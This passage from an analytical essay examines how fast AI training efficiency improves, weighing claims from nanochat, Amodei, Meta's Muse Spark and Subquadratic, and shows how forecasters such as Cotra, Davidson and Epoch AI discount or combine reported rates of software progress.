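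Later nanochat records show the effect of data more directly. In March 2026, switching to a different public dataset cut the training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a gain of 1.37x. Karpathy had already tried several other datasets, and none had helped. The new record only narrowly met the required score of 0.2565, averaging 0.2571 over seven runs. Three of the runs fell short, and without the highest-scoring run the average would have too. The doubt this raised didn't last, because a few days later a version with improvements found by AI agents averaged 0.2690 in 1.80 hours. RepoPilot lists a time of 1.65 hours by March 14, which at $24 per hour for the machine is about $40, or less than a thousandth of the 2019 cost.

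One of the records doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. Karpathy saved about 4% by doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which makes each training step slightly worse but faster. The change required new software and works only on chips that support 8-bit arithmetic, so the saving can reasonably count as a hardware gain or a software gain, but not both.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

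Developers know much more than outsiders about their own gains, and Amodei has given one of the few public accounts of them. His "compute multiplier" is roughly a compute-equivalent gain measured in money. He writes that every leading company regularly finds many multipliers of about 1.2x, some of about 2x and occasionally one of about 10x. Companies then use the savings to train better models, so their spending keeps rising.

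Amodei recalls that his team estimated a rate of 1.68x per year in 2020, which is equivalent to Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition. He guesses that the rate is now about 4x. It is unclear what the 4x covers, because he says in the same passage that new hardware has the same effect as better algorithms and that the 1.68x left hardware out. If the 4x includes a 1.3x yearly improvement in computation per dollar, about 3.1x remains for everything else.

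A company's internal list of multipliers could also overstate the total gain, because gains overlap when a company combines them and some disappear in larger models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

### Whether the multipliers count gains twice

Byrnes argues that the 4x figure probably comes from double counting. Seven years of progress at 4x per year would come to 16,384x. He reads Amodei's account as implying at least 3,000x over that period, since three of the very large multipliers alone would multiply to 1,000x. He cannot reconcile this with the modest changes to transformers since 2018, though he stresses that he has never trained a language model.

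He gives two examples of how the double counting could happen. Suppose Anthropic achieves 60% utilisation and then buys more chips. The larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so utilisation drops to 40%, and engineers work to bring it back up to 60%. They have improved the software by 1.5x, but utilisation has only returned to its earlier level. If someone counts both the additional chips and the 1.5x, the total is 50% too high. In the second example, a new chip supports a more efficient number format, and engineers adapt the training code to use it. The resulting 1.3x saving may appear once as an algorithmic gain and again as better hardware.

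Whether a forecaster counts something twice depends on what they multiply the rate by.

| Growth that the forecaster starts from | What the multiplier should add |
|---|---|
| Spending on training | Cheaper hardware, net changes in utilisation, algorithms and data |
| Peak computation of the chips | Net changes in utilisation, algorithms and data |
| FLOP that the training runs performed | Algorithms and data |

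For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing 4x per year. If all of that growth went into training, multiplying it by a 4x yearly efficiency gain that includes hardware would correctly give 16x per year. Multiplying the same gain by growth in FLOP would count cheaper chips twice. If chips gave 1.3x more computation per dollar each year, the error would reach 2.9x after four years.

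Several commenters on Byrnes's post defended higher estimates. One pointed out that Amodei was guessing today's rate, not the average since 2018. If the annual rate had climbed steadily from 1.68x to 4x over seven years, the total gain would be about 800x, not far from the 600x fall in the cost of matching GPT-2. Byrnes conceded the point about wording but doubted that progress had sped up so much, because easy improvements should have been more common in 2020. The commenter replied that many more people now work on the problem.

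The commenter who collected the utilisation figures used them to argue that software tuning had contributed less than 2x since 2019. Byrnes had allowed for 20x in an earlier version of his post, but he accepted the data and revised the post. But flat utilisation also fits his first example, in which engineers keep repairing the losses that come with larger clusters. The same commenter listed 15 techniques that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, so the algorithms may have improved more than their experiments show.

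Another reader had assumed that compute multipliers include better training data, and quoted the policy writer Dean Ball describing them that way. Byrnes doesn't think Amodei's wording supports this. If data do count, the 4x figure is easier to believe, but it covers more than algorithms. Byrnes has shown that Amodei's guess is too vague to multiply by anything else, but not that Amodei made the error. The most defensible reading is that costs have recently fallen by about 4x per year from all sources combined.

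### Muse Spark's tenfold saving

When Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it said that it had rebuilt its pretraining methods over nine months, with changes to architecture, optimization and data, and could now match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with "over an order of magnitude less compute". To measure the savings in compute, Meta trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to them and compared the FLOP needed to reach a specific level of performance.

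The claim therefore concerns FLOP rather than money, so hardware prices and utilisation don't affect it. It covers only pretraining and includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms. It also relies on a curve fitted to small models. If the new and old methods scale differently, the gain depends on the performance level Meta chose. To check the claim, an outsider would need to see the curve at several performance levels and know whether Meta retrained small models with the old method and tuned them as much as the new ones.

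The baseline was probably weak. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), the Llama models had received a "middling reaction" from users and in independent rankings. Maverick came out in April 2025, a year before Muse Spark. If its methods were a year behind the best ones at the time, Meta had two years of progress to catch up on, which at 3x per year comes to 9x. In that case, Meta could have achieved nearly the whole gain by adopting methods its competitors already knew.

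A 10x gain in a year would not be extraordinary by other estimates either. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess is that software progress is now about 10x per year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. His figure includes post-training, so the comparison is loose. Meta's post also calls Muse Spark significantly more efficient than "the leading base models available for comparison". That would be more impressive than beating Maverick, but Meta could presumably compare it only with models whose weights are public, which excludes its strongest closed rivals.

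The arithmetic check is impossible here. *Life After Llama* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods among the things Meta didn't disclose, and systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* notes that the launch materials gave no cluster size, chip type, total FLOP or training time. Muse Spark's fourth place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is good evidence that it is capable, but Meta has enough hardware to train a model like that inefficiently. A gain of around 10x over Maverick is plausible, but someone estimating progress at the frontier should count only a small part of it.

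### A thousandfold claim about attention

A month later the startup Subquadratic claimed a far larger gain, that its model SubQ was 1,000 times as efficient as existing transformers, according to VentureBeat's *Subquadratic Claims 1,000x AI Efficiency Gain, Researchers Skeptical* (2026). Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. SubQ is supposed to avoid this quadratic growth.

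Even without any details of the method, we can calculate the most it could save. In each layer of a standard transformer of width d, the weights take about 24d² operations per token. Attention over a text of n tokens takes about 2nd more on average. If attention became free, the total work would fall by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{n}{12d}.$$

In a large model with a width of 8,192, the factor is 1.08 for a text of 8,000 tokens and about 11 for a million. It reaches 1,000 only at about 98 million tokens. The 1,000x saving could be correct for the attention step alone or for extraordinarily long inputs, but not for ordinary pretraining, where most passages are short. Many current models also already use forms of attention that need less compute, so standard attention would be a weak baseline.

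Researchers asked for independent verification, and the data company Appen later tested the model. Demystify quotes Appen's director of generative AI research as telling MIT Technology Review that the results "validated their architecture". A test like this can show that a finished model handles long documents quickly and accurately, but not how much computation its training took.

### Evidence that can settle a claim

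This table lists types of evidence from strongest to weakest for estimating how much training computation a method saves.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replication at several scales, with equal tuning | The size of the gain and its trend | Whether the trend continues to frontier scale |
| Public code and data | The exact method, and a way for others to test it | The gain itself, until someone reruns the comparison |
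| Adoption by competitors | That the method is worth using in expensive runs | How large the gain is |
| An outside audit of training records | The tokens, hours and FLOP of the final run | Whether the baseline was well tuned |
| Public weights, or an outside test of the model | Its size, or its capability | The computation behind it |
| The company's own scaling curves | That the claim is plausible | Most of what an outsider wants to know |

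Replication comes first because no other evidence tests both sides of the comparison. Anyone can rerun the newer side of the nanochat comparison for less than $100. Replicating DeepSeek-V3 takes skill as well as money. Interconnects estimated that only three to five other laboratories had done similar engineering well. Most such laboratories are competitors with little reason to publish a careful comparison.

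What competitors build provides some evidence, as when the makers of Kimi K2 adopted Muon. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how academics came close to reproducing the protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and how several companies followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less computation. These cases show that the original advances were real, but they don't confirm any particular efficiency figure, because the followers used their own methods and knew that the goal was reachable.

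An audit could rank higher if the auditor could also order new training runs with the old method. An auditor with access only to records could have confirmed DeepSeek's figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens, but not whether a rival had trained its older model with sensible settings.

### What secrecy hides

When a company keeps its methods secret, outsiders can at best put limits on the computation. The number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the run give a maximum, but for DeepSeek-V3 that maximum is about six times the computation implied by its token count. For Muse Spark there is no public maximum. Outsiders also can't see repeated passes through the data, the computation spent on post-training, any teacher models or how the older model was tuned. The tuning is the hardest to recover, because even the company may never have tried to find the old method's best settings.

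Secrecy can also make progress look slower than it is. A company with a large real gain may say nothing, since an explanation would help its rivals. A startup looking for investors has a strong incentive to announce even a smaller gain. Public claims are therefore a biased sample, and the lack of a convincing announcement in a given year is weak evidence that no progress occurred.

Gopher, which DeepMind described in 2021, may be an example. The commenter who collected the utilisation figures compared it with Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, two public model families from 2023. Gopher reached the same scores on the HellaSwag reasoning test with about a tenth of the computation, even though DeepMind had used the inefficient Kaplan rule to divide its computing budget. Nothing in DeepMind's paper obviously explains the difference. Byrnes suspects the training data, which included about 20 times as much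 text from books, but he accepts that better settings or unpublished methods could also explain it. Dating this gain by the public models would place it at least two years too late.

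## Discounting reported rates in a forecast

Published estimates of software progress for language models vary so much that a forecaster can't simply look up a rate. In his February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho found that their error bars run from about 1.1x to 300x per year. Over four years, 1.1x per year compounds to less than 1.5x, and 300x per year to about 8 billion x.

Ho's best guess is 10x per year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. As of September 2026, it was the most recent yearly rate in the work on software progress that Epoch AI lists. It covers all training, including post-training. Ho reached it by judgment and says it might change from day to day. He also finds so high a rate hard to reconcile with how little the algorithms seem to have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x per year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be nearly a million times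 as efficient as GPT-2's.

Some published rates are probably too high. Each rate needs corrections for the errors of its own method, rather than a single discount applied to all of them.

### From published rates to a range

1. Name the quantity. A forecast about a cap on training runs needs the rate at a fixed scale, while other forecasts need either the frontier rate or the catch-up rate.

2. Sort the sources by method. Sums of published gains, trends fitted to finished models, lines through the cheapest models, retraining experiments and company statements all go wrong in different ways. Several estimates based on the same models count as roughly one source.

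3. Correct each source in logarithms, and only for errors that its method can make.

4. Add what the source leaves out. Most omissions push the rate up, because public data rarely cover post-training or secret methods.

5. Combine the corrected rates into a range. It should be wide enough to cover the disagreement between methods, and it should never average a catch-up rate with a frontier rate.

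The third step uses logarithms because gains compound. Suppose a forecaster believes that only half of a rate of 3x per year is real. Halving the rate's logarithm gives 1.73x per year, or 9x over four years. Halving the logarithm of the four-year total of 81x also gives 9x. Halving the multipliers instead gives inconsistent answers. The annual rate becomes 1.5x, which compounds to about 5x over four years, but halving the four-year total gives about 40x.

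### Shrinking a single claim

Statisticians correct noisy measurements by shrinkage, which moves each one toward the average. Let y be the logarithm of the gain that a paper reports and x the logarithm of the true gain. If true gains are typically close to zero and the errors are as likely to be negative as positive, the best estimate of x is

$$\hat{x} = \rho\,y, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

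σ_x measures how much true gains vary between papers, σ_e measures how much the errors vary, and ρ is the share of the variance in reported gains that comes from true gains. In a hypothetical field where σ_x is 0.1 and σ_e is 0.2, ρ is 0.2. A claimed gain of 2x then shrinks to 2^0.2, or about 1.15x.

Errors from weak baselines don't average out to zero, because they nearly always favor the new method. A forecaster should therefore subtract the average bias before shrinking the rest. Few fields have enough retests to estimate the two separately, so in practice the forecaster has to use a cruder number, the share of the claimed log gain that survived retesting. Most of the optimizer papers claimed 2x, and Wen and colleagues found about 1.1x for the best methods in their largest models. The surviving share is

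$$\frac{\ln 1.1}{\ln 2} \approx 0.14.$$

This 14% is a reasonable first guess for a new optimizer paper that copies its baseline's settings from an old one. Eight of the ten papers claimed the same 2x gain, which is too little variation to tell whether larger claims went with larger true gains, so the 14% is not an estimate of ρ.

The share of a reported gain that holds up varies even among optimizers. In models of up to 520 million parameters, the matrix-based methods gained about 1.3x rather than the claimed 2x, which is 38% of the claimed gain in log terms. Xin's variant of Muon kept only 7% of its apparent gain after tuning. In document retrieval, DRMM kept about half of its improvement and BERT's gain held up, so a discount based on optimizers would have been far too large for either.

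Applying the discount to an end-to-end estimate is a worse mistake, because such estimates are not based on the papers' claims. The discount would reduce 3x per year to 3^0.14, or about 1.16x, which is nearly as slow as the 1.12x that direct experiments make very unlikely.

### Correcting a fitted trend

The errors in a fitted trend are smaller in some ways and harder to measure in others. The table uses the language-model trend, which has an 8-month halving time, or a continuous rate of 1.04 per year. The forecast is for the frontier and assumes that training budgets keep growing roughly as they did in the data.

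| Contribution to the continuous yearly rate | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted trend, allowing for selection bias | 0.52 | 1.04 | 2.08 |
| Correction for worse tuning of early models | −0.15 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Gains from post-training | 0 | 0.58 | 1.10 |
| Total | 0.37 | 1.54 | 3.18 |
| As a yearly multiplier | 1.4x | 4.7x | 24x |

In the first row, selection bias could halve or double the rate. The assumption in the second row is that early models wasted twice as much computation as recent ones, or four times as much in the low case, and that the difference disappeared over nine years.

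The post-training row is the least well supported. Its central value assumes one 10x gain every four years, with each gain about the size of the one from early reasoning models. The high value of 3x per year comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Epoch AI describes that figure as an informal estimate with no reasoning behind it.

The totals in the low and high columns give too wide a range, because the errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the distances from the central values combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.78 on the low side and 1.17 on the high side. The range is then about 2.1x to 15x per year. If each row's range has an 80% chance of containing the true value, the combined range has roughly the same chance.

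The exact figures depend on subjective judgments, especially about post-training, but their relative sizes are informative. Correcting for weak baselines lowers the central estimate from about 5.0x to 4.7x, while selection bias and post-training can each change it by far more. Work on either of those two would therefore improve the forecast more than refining the baseline correction.

A forecaster who starts from Ho's 10x should skip most of these steps. Ho had already considered selection bias, post-training and benchmark gaming when he chose that number, so subtracting them would count them twice.

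### How Cotra and Davidson lowered their rates

Two well-known forecasts applied a large discount, and both now seem to have underestimated algorithmic progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated when someone could afford to train a "transformative" AI model. For algorithmic progress, she relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition and lengthened it to two to three years.

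Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's reasons for the adjustment. Image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark, and many researchers could work on it directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could measure progress toward training one with less compute. That progress might also require advances on several partly separate problems, such as vision and language. Cotra said she had done very little research on these trends and that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment.

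She accepted the gain on ImageNet but doubted that it would carry over to something much harder, so her discount had little to do with illusory gains.

Tom Davidson followed her in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which models how fast AI would go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. He divided the growth rate of efficiency on ImageNet (52% per year) by that of research spending on computer vision (about 20%) and got returns to research of roughly 2.5, which he then halved to 1.25. At that value, with research spending growing 25% per year, efficiency would grow at a continuous rate of 0.31, or about 1.4x per year.

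Davidson saw arguments in both directions. Researchers probably measure progress where it is fastest, which supports a discount. But some new algorithms save more computation in large training runs than in small ones, so efficiency could improve faster for an advanced model than for an image classifier. He tested values from 0.8 to 5 and found that using 2.5 would make AGI arrive about three years earlier. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks.

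According to Astral Codex Ten, a 2025 review by John Crox compared Cotra and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch AI's later estimates. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 30% per year, but Epoch AI estimated 200% (3x). They had also expected effective compute to grow 3.6x per year, but the new estimate was 10.7x. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in effective compute.

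Most of the error came from relying on one study of image recognition, rather than from the discount. As continuous annual rates, the discounted 30% per year is 0.26, the undiscounted ImageNet rate is 0.52, and 3x per year is 1.10. Dropping the discount would therefore have closed only about 30% of the gap.

The 3x estimate also has its own problems, so it isn't a reliable measure of how wrong the earlier forecasts were. Retraining experiments and the NanoGPT speedrun give about 1.6x for efficiency in small models at a fixed scale. If that is the relevant quantity, Cotra's starting point of 1.68x was nearly right and only her adjustment was wrong.

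### Rates in later forecasting models

Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model also starts from algorithmic progress in image recognition but treats the discount as uncertain. It multiplies the yearly growth, in orders of magnitude, by a "domain transfer multiplier" that Epoch AI's staff chose in an internal poll. In the model, the multiplier has a median of about 0.66 and roughly a one-in-five chance of exceeding 1, which would mean faster progress toward transformative AI than in image recognition.

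The starting rate is less clear, because the description gives 0.4 orders of magnitude per year (2.5x) but the specification of the simulation uses 0.55 (3.5x). The median multiplier reduces these to 1.8x and 2.3x. The model also caps the total gain, with a median cap of about 160,000 times the 2023 level.

Forecasters in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute chose even lower rates. They included superforecasters, who are people with strong records in predicting world events. Hadshar compares their answers for 2024 to 2030 with an earlier version of Epoch AI's range.

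| Source | Orders of magnitude per year | Yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier version (80% interval) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 1.6x to 4.5x |
| Tournament experts (90% interval) | 0.15 to 0.23 | 1.4x to 1.7x |
| Tournament superforecasters (90% interval) | 0.09 to 0.20 | 1.2x to 1.6x |

The tournament's forecasters were probably overconfident, even if their central values turn out to be right for some definition of progress. Their intervals are very narrow for a quantity that researchers still can't measure to within a factor of several.

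Newer models tend to calculate the rate of software progress instead of fixing it in advance. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE calculate software efficiency from research labour and computation, then multiply it by training computation. Its own model adds "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, which improves as AI systems do. Software progress can then speed up when AI takes over research or slow down when there is too little computation for experiments.

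One of its developers also adjusted the final date, moving his median for the full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Adjusting the date directly is sensible for unknown errors, because nobody can say which input they would affect. But it makes the discount harder to check, since a later test of the software rate wouldn't show whether the extra delay was justified.

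### A thousandfold rise in effective compute

How much a discount changes a forecast depends on what else is growing. If training computation grows by a factor c per year and software efficiency by a factor m, effective compute rises 1,000-fold in

$$T = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln c + \ln m}$$

years. With computation growing 4.1x per year, this takes about 2.75 years at 3x software progress and 3.7 years at 1.6x. Reducing 3x to 1.6x removes 57% of the logarithmic rate of software progress but makes the wait only a third longer, because computation supplies more than half of the growth in the first case.

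| Growth in training computation | Software at 10x | Software at 3x | Software at 1.6x | No software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1x per year | 1.9 years | 2.75 years | 3.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 1.5x per year | 2.6 years | 4.6 years | 7.9 years | 17 years |
| None | 3.0 years | 6.3 years | 14.7 years | Never |

The discount matters much more if spending on computation slows. At a fixed budget, the same change from 3x to 1.6x adds more than eight years to the forecast. A regulator deciding how long a cap on training runs will remain effective therefore needs a much better estimate of software progress than someone extrapolating the current growth in spending.

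According to Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's report, his best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. For a 10,000-fold rise, all the times in the table would be a third longer.

### When the gain depends on scale

The formula assumes that computation and software grow independently. This fails if part of the measured software progress came from running the same algorithms on larger budgets. Let g_C be the continuous growth rate of computation, g_A the rate at which new discoveries improve efficiency at a fixed scale, and γ the exponent that describes how the gain from existing algorithms grows with computation. Then effective compute grows at the rate

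$$g_{\text{eff}} = g_C + \gamma g_C + g_A,$$

and a study of past models that ignores scale will report the last two terms together as software progress.

Suppose the study reports 3x per year, a logarithmic rate of 1.10, from a period when computation grew 4.1x per year, a rate of 1.41. If γ is 0.39, the value from the small experiments comparing transformers with LSTMs, larger budgets and new discoveries each contributed 0.55. While computation keeps growing at 4.1x per year, the simple multiplication still gives the right answer. If growth slows to 1.5x per year, the contribution from larger budgets falls too, and a 1,000-fold rise in effective computation takes 6.2 years instead of the 4.6 years given by the simple multiplication. With no growth in computation, it takes 12.6 years instead of 6.3.

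That value of γ comes from tiny models and may be too high for large ones, so these times are only illustrative. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought puts the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400x (about 3.5x per year) along the growing compute frontier, compared with 155x (1.9x per year) at a constant 10^18 FLOP.

Using mismatched reference algorithms can cause another error. If a forecaster estimates how much computation a future capability would require with 2023's transformers, the rate of software progress must also be measured against 2023's transformers. A rate measured against LSTMs includes the transformer's growing advantage over them, which the computation estimate already takes into account, so multiplying the two counts that advantage twice.

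Computation can also affect software progress through research. According to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need computation. The paper predicts that halving the growth rate of computation would also halve the growth rate of AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. If this is right, a forecaster who assumes slower growth in computation but keeps software progress at its historical rate would overestimate AI progress.

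Scale dependence can also raise a forecast. Forethought points out that larger budgets may make new kinds of algorithms useful, in which case past progress is a poor guide to what researchers will find later. An algorithm that gives a 3x gain today might give a 100x gain on a much larger budget. This is a good reason to raise the top of the forecast's range, but there is little evidence for how much to raise it.

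### The case against a large discount

The strongest argument for high rates is that the data leave out secret methods. Retraining experiments never include them, and a fitted trend reflects them only if outsiders know how much computation the models used. Outsiders don't know this for many of the best commercial models, so secret gains are most likely to be missing at the frontier, where forecasters most need data on them.

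Post-training is a larger omission, since the 3x trend for language models covers only pretraining. Epoch AI says there are too few public figures on post-training computation to estimate a reliable trend. If pretraining and post-training each improved 3x per year, the total would be 9x, close to Ho's best guess, although he doesn't say that he derived it this way. Ho also thinks that training for benchmarks should make us only slightly more sceptical of high rates, because models generalize somewhat beyond the tests.

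Different methods also tend to give rates of several-fold per year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates about 3.5x, based partly on how time horizons increase with training compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in one family share most of their methods, so this comparison should be less vulnerable to selection bias than a fit across many developers. It covers only two families, and many of the other estimates share data. Still, it would be surprising if all the estimates were so wrong that the true frontier rate was close to 1.1x.

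In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes accepts that post-training matters but objects to including it in an exponential trend in efficiency. Reinforcement learning and image handling let models do new things, so it may make no sense to ask how much more computation an older method would have needed. He also argues that much engineering work only adapts software to new chips and larger models, so its gains on each setup reach a ceiling instead of compounding. These are good reasons for a forecast to count a gain like that from reasoning models once, when it arrives, and to assume another only with evidence that one is coming.
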